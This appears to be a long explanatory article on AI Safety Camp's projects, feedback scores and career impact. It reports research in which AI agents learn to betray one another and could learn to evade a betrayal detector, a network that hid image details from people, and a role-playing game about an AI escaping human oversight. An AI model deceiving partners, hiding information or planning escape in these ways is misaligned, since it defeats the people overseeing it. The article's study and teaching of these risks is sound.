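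The team had more hypotheses than it could test, and in June it posted *Ten experiments in modularity, which we'd like you to run!* on the forum LessWrong. A basic test would train one network on pairs of handwritten digits, repeatedly switching the task between finding their sum and finding their difference, and train a second network only on the sum. If switching goals favours modules in ordinary training, the first network should end up with more separate parts for reading the two digits.

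Measuring modularity requires a definition of what counts as a separate group of neurons. A common measure compares the number of connections within groups to the number expected by chance. However, two neurons may have a strong connection that carries no useful information, or affect each other through a long chain of weak ones. The team took up this problem in a later post, *What Is The True Name of Modularity?* Until it is solved, two groups of researchers could run the same experiment and disagree about the result. At the end of the camp, the team had a well-organised set of theories but did not yet know which ones hold for neural networks.

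### Agents that break their word

The betrayal team wanted to find out when AI agents learn to deceive one another, and whether a penalty could stop them. It defined betrayal as a mismatch between what an agent signals and what it then does. A program can check for this mismatch without inferring the agent's intentions.

*Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* (2022), the team's final presentation, describes three environments. One was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do badly if both defect. In this version, each player knew its own rewards for future rounds but not the other's, so the two had to negotiate. The slides include a two-round example. The last row of this table adds what happens if the first player breaks the deal.

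| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in both rounds | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| They agree to take turns defecting | 9 + 2 = 11 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Player 1 defects again in round 2 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Taking turns is better for both players than constant cooperation. But once Player 1 has had its turn, it gains a point by breaking its promise, which leaves Player 2 six points worse off.

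In another environment, two agents gather food on separate grids. Each can see only the other's grid, so each depends on its partner to tell it where its food is. Food moves between the grids every round, so an agent that misleads its partner may later get the food that its partner missed. But hunger distorts an agent's messages, so an agent that starves its partner gets worse directions. The third environment lets agents choose their partners as well as their signals.

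None of this had produced results when the camp ended in June. The partner-choice environment was behind schedule because its developer had been too busy and the work was "unexpectedly hard". Whoever was working on the prisoner's dilemma had got stuck and then become absorbed in selection theorems, the modularity team's subject. The food-gathering game was nearly ready, and the team planned to run its betrayal experiments in July and its penalty experiments in August.

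That game did lead to a workshop paper, which one member lists, along with the code, under *AI Safety Activities*. In these early experiments, betrayal emerged in training and deceptive agents did better than honest ones. A classifier could detect betrayal from the agents' behaviour better than guessing based on probabilities. The paper only proposed the next step, which was to subtract reward whenever the classifier detected betrayal. That step matters most because an agent under such a penalty could become honest or could learn to betray in ways that the classifier misses.

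### Side effects, memes and a game

Fabian Schimpf and Lukas Fluri worked on side effects, the damage an agent does because its reward leaves something out. For example, a robot rewarded only for fetching a box has no reason to walk around a vase. One remedy is to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings, but a crude penalty also discourages changes that people want, and may reward the agent for stopping people from changing things. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri, 2022) describes problems that this research had yet to solve.

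Memetics is the study of how ideas and habits, or "memes", spread by imitation, much as genes spread by reproduction. Harriet Farlow, Nate Rush and Claudio Ceruti applied it to AI in three posts. In the first, Farlow suggests that the spread of memes may be a third goal, besides the one that training rewards and the one that the system learns, and that it need not serve either of them. For instance, a religion that requires its priests to be celibate can spread although the priests have no children. AI systems that learn from one another's output might pass on habits in the same way. The posts offer an analogy and questions for further research but no experiment, and Farlow notes that memetics is itself contentious. Getting from the analogy to a prediction would require showing that a habit can spread among AI systems even when neither training nor the systems' own goals favour it.

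Another team made *The Treacherous Turn*, a tabletop role-playing game in which the players jointly control an AI trying to escape human oversight. The name is an established term for the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending. Kokotajlo announced the game in a LessWrong post in November 2022. The game is more a teaching tool than a piece of research. Players have to work out what an AI would need at each stage, such as money, computers or human helpers, and where people might notice.

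Two participants also published posts that were not team results. Kirchner wrote about how to assign consistent values to options when someone's preferences are circular (they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). Jan Czechowski revisited a known case in which a neural network learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. The network had hidden details of the photographs in the maps, too faintly for people to see, because that made it easier to restore the originals.

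## Did remote projects help people become researchers?

The organisers describe AI Safety Camp as mainly a training programme where people learn research by trying it. A team that published little could still be worthwhile if its members found out whether they liked the work, got better at it or met future colleagues.

### How participants rated the camp

The organisers asked participants in the online editions to fill in feedback forms. These averages come from AI Safety Camp's statistics and are out of 5 except where marked.

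| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors and feedback | 3.72 | 3.58 | 4.11 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.83 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Satisfaction with own productivity | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.53 |
| Likely to ask a teammate for help | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.21 |
| Likely to ask someone outside the team for help | 3.28 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| Would recommend to a friend (out of 10) | 8.44 | 8.21 | 8.68 |
| Forms returned | 19 from 24 participants | 18 from 22 participants, plus 1 external collaborator | 19 from 45 participants |

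The mentoring score rose by about half a point in 2022, when mentors began proposing the research problems. But fewer than half of that year's participants returned a form. If the other 26 had rated mentoring 3.2 on average, the improvement would have disappeared. People who had lost interest in their projects were probably less likely to return one.

Overall satisfaction didn't change between 2021 and 2022, so any improvement in mentoring didn't make people happier with the camp as a whole. Participants gave their own productivity fairly low marks in all three years. Part-time work doesn't seem to explain this, because the 2020 camp, which was built around a ten-day event, scored almost the same as the 2021 one.

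Participants also became less willing to contact people outside their own team, and the score for willingness fell again in 2023, to 2.50. This may be because the camp grew, so each person knew a smaller share of the others. The new order of events probably contributed too, since participants in 2022 joined a team straight away instead of first discussing ideas with one another.

The residential camps of 2018 and 2019 scored between 4.46 and 4.76 for how people felt about the camp, higher than any of the online editions in the table. However, when the camp moved online, the organisers also changed the question that year to ask how satisfied people were, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The residential camps also scored higher on whether people would recommend the camp to a friend. Prague and Madrid scored 4.71 and 4.58 out of 5, equivalent to about 9.4 and 9.2 out of 10. People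 probably liked the residential camps better, though anyone willing to travel abroad for ten days may have been keener to begin with.

### Trying research out

Charlie Steiner's interviews give a better idea of what people got out of their projects, although he spoke to nobody from the 2022 cohort. Before the interviews, he thought the camp's main value was "signalling", or giving people something to show future employers and collaborators. He attributed 35% of the value to this and 25% to the research itself. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, he revised this to 35% for testing fit (trying research to learn whether one can do it and wants to), 30% for signalling and 15% for the research. These percentages are one person's impressions, but Ellen wrote that they matched his own for the first five editions.

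Steiner's interviewees had picked projects that excited them, but they knew the camp was short and mostly wanted to make something they could be proud of. Several came away with new research ideas only loosely related to their project. Others decided that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner counts as a success. People risk less by finding this out in about 100 hours than by finding it out after leaving a job.

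Steiner was surprised that mentors mattered little. Most only had time to make occasional suggestions and comment on the final report, so the teams made the decisions themselves. The 2022 redesign may have changed this, since the mentoring score was higher, but Ellen's early impressions of that edition were mixed. About three mentors felt a little negative and three others felt somewhat to very positive. At least half of the teams departed from their mentors' plans, so many participants were still making important research decisions themselves.

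The interviewees did not miss meeting in person. Ellen thought conceptual work might go better face to face, and guessed that 35% of the value of future retreats would come from the research itself and only 15% from testing fit.

Some people did make lasting contacts online. A 61-year-old novelist with a doctorate in AI, who worked on the tabletop game in 2022, commented under Steiner's post that he had made friendships he expected to keep. He had joined mostly to learn and meet people, not to become a researcher. He felt he knew much less about alignment than he had thought at the start, but he planned to use what he had learned in his next novel.

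The value of signalling depends on whether employers can tell good work from bad. The organisers had considered assessing participants and recommending the best to senior researchers, but decided against it because they thought it would make people compete instead of collaborating. Employers therefore had to judge participants by their projects. In a later survey of alumni from all editions, 14 of 20 said they had listed their camp work on applications, and two of those 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job.

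### How many became researchers?

That survey was part of an impact assessment by the consultancy Arb Research. In a January 2024 funding appeal, AI Safety Camp reported Arb's preliminary finding that the programme produced one new AI safety researcher for roughly every $12,000 to $30,000 spent.

Arb looked up the publications of 101 people from the 2020, 2021 and 2022 editions. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. From this and the survey, Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants in a future camp would become researchers when they otherwise would not have.

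To turn this into a cost per new researcher, it used a hypothetical camp of 100 people with a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000. The table shows the result for each budget.

| | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 new researchers | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 new researchers | $6,000 | $30,000 |

The published range pairs the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high rate. This would be reasonable if the extra money doubled the number of new researchers, but Arb had no evidence that it would. The full range in the table is $6,000 to $60,000.

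The two budgets are close to the $58,000 and $313,000 that AI Safety Camp had proposed for a minimal and a full online edition. Past editions had recorded much lower spending, so the calculation applies the success rate of cheaper camps to the costs of more expensive ones. The full edition was also meant for about 160 people, at which size $313,000 would come to between $20,000 and $39,000 per new researcher.

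Eight people is a small number to base a forecast on. If we treat the 101 people as a random sample of those such camps attract, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 4% to 15%. With Arb's two budgets, the cost per researcher could then be from $4,000 to $75,000.

That interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that some of the eight would have become researchers anyway, which Arb had no comparison group to check. The camp turned down 180 applicants for its 2022 edition. Following those who narrowly missed a place would have given some idea of how many people enter the field without the camp's help.

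The method could also miss people who made a career of continuing their camp project, because Arb excluded work that grew out of those projects. The 101 people outnumber the 91 participants who joined the three editions according to the camp's statistics. Arb may have included external collaborators or people who were admitted but never joined.

In the survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. But the camp had 249 alumni, and those with a success story had more reason to reply. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the rate was only 1.6% of alumni.

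Arb was not fully independent either. The camp's organisers paid for the assessment and commented on a draft, and both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni. Arb tried to reduce this conflict of interest by having Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, lead the work. He had expected virtually everyone to be heading into the field already, and the clear exceptions surprised him. Ellen still advised readers to treat the report with some scepticism.

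Arb also compared its result with the $53,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid people to build their skills. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but many alumni needed such a grant, or another training programme, before anyone would employ them. The camp's cost per researcher therefore covers only part of the training that led to a research career.

### Who credits the camp?

The strongest individual case is Lucius Bushnaq, from the 2022 modularity team. He wrote that the sixth edition got him into the field and that no other formal programme he knew of could have replaced it. His team's project received a follow-up grant of $125,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. By January 2024 Bushnaq was working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose interpretability work still drew on his ideas from the camp. He estimated that four of the six people on its interpretability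 team were camp alumni.

Two of Apollo's co-founders took part in the camp, Lee Sharkey in 2021 and Marius Hobbhahn in 2022. That alone doesn't show that the camp was responsible for their careers. Sharkey already had good research ideas in 2021, when he thought of the CoinRun test that another team made famous. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp and returned to organise it in 2023, cited Hobbhahn's later publications as a sign of what alumni achieve, but she was unsure how far the most successful alumni would have got without the camp.

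Jamie Bernardi, from the 2021 team that built cautious agents, later co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. His teammate David Reber had arrived with a research plan and a grant application, so he was clearly already pursuing research. Arb also thought the camp had played only a small part in the career of Rai Pokorny, a software engineer at Google who later joined OpenAI's alignment team. It named Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, among the eight people who had plausibly changed direction.

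Sometimes the camp may only have brought forward a career that would have happened anyway, which is still useful. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab grew out of a project in the 2023 edition, guessed that without it he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later.

Follow-up grants were similarly uneven. AI Safety Camp lists $49,000 for two projects from 2021 and $135,000 for two from 2022. The modularity team received more than two thirds of the combined total. These grants show that funders thought some of the work was worth continuing, but most of the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also paid for much of the camp.

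### The argument over quality

By January 2024 the organisers had run out of money for salaries and warned that the ninth edition might be the last. A commenter on their appeal suspected that funders had good reasons not to support it. Only two of the papers the camp listed dated from after 2021, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. He also thought that the best applicants now went to MATS, a full-time programme that pairs a small group of fellows with well-known researchers. He argued that counting new researchers, as Arb had done, was the wrong measure because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work.

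Sorting the papers by edition instead of publication date makes the comparison worse for 2022. The journal paper, on soft maximin, and the conference paper, on goal misgeneralization, both began in the 2021 edition. The 2022 edition had twice as many participants but produced only workshop papers and less formal work. Two papers are weak evidence of a trend, though, and experienced researchers who joined after the camp contributed a lot to the one on goal misgeneralization.

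The organisers replied that publications were the wrong test. Ellen pointed out that they had never aimed for papers in prestigious venues, and Linsefors argued that most of the value came from the skills people gained. She accepted that a lack of very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp. She also mentioned one recent participant who regretted joining because they would have learned more from other activities.

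Linsefors thought the comparison with MATS missed the point of the camp. MATS tries to find the best people and give them the best mentors, so it has to turn away many others worth training, and its full-time schedule excludes people who can't leave their jobs. Some participants went on to MATS, which she took as evidence that the camp finds people whom MATS does not yet recognise. They may equally have been good enough to get in without the camp. A 2022 participant who had done both found MATS more useful, but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper.

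The two programmes still differ greatly in what they provide. For autumn 2026, MATS offered ten weeks of full-time research with housing, travel, a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for computing. Steiner thought the camp suited people who were unsure of themselves, few of whom would be ready to commit to a full-time programme.

Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, raised a different objection. He still felt good about the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but he had recommended against supporting the 2023 edition because he was unenthusiastic about almost all of its proposed projects and thought their leaders were markedly weaker than in previous years. He had considered funding only the few teams he liked. His objection does not show that the 2021 and 2022 editions were poor, but it does make their results a less reliable guide to later camps.

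Bushnaq disagreed about the later projects. From a brief look at the 2024 list, he thought they were no worse on average than those of his own year, which surprised him because established mentors had not proposed them. He had also given the camp €5,000 of his own money. His support is good evidence that the 2022 edition worked for him, but people who got nothing from it had little reason to join the discussion.

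### From mentors to research leads

The organisers returned to an in-person format once, in October 2022, when 11 invited researchers took part in the ten-day retreat near Prague. Ellen had planned it to be more like a research lab, where experienced alumni would invite others to explore a neglected topic. It cost about $2,000 a person, even though the organisers withheld promised stipends after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had paid for some of their grants. They collected feedback only in conversation, so there are no scores to compare with those of the online editions.

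The 2023 edition was online again, but mentors no longer set the problems. Instead, applicants could propose a project and run its team as a research lead. The organisers admitted 14 of the 22 people who applied to do this. Research leads also interviewed and chose their own teammates, so the organisers did not have to judge whether hundreds of applicants suited specialised projects. Unlike the 2022 mentors, research leads had to take an active part in the research and did not need to be well known.

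This made it much easier to expand. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the 2024 edition had 159 participants and only two staff. However, participants' overall satisfaction fell from 4.16 in 2021 and 2022 to 3.88 in 2023, then partly recovered to 4.05 in 2024.

The camp has stayed online and part-time since then, although from 2024 it has lasted about three months instead of five. For the January to April 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp asked project leads, as it now calls them, to work at least ten hours a week. It had no money for general stipends. The projects ranged from technical work on monitoring AI models to a YouTube channel about the risk of losing control of AI. In early 2026 the organisers were raising money for a twelfth edition.
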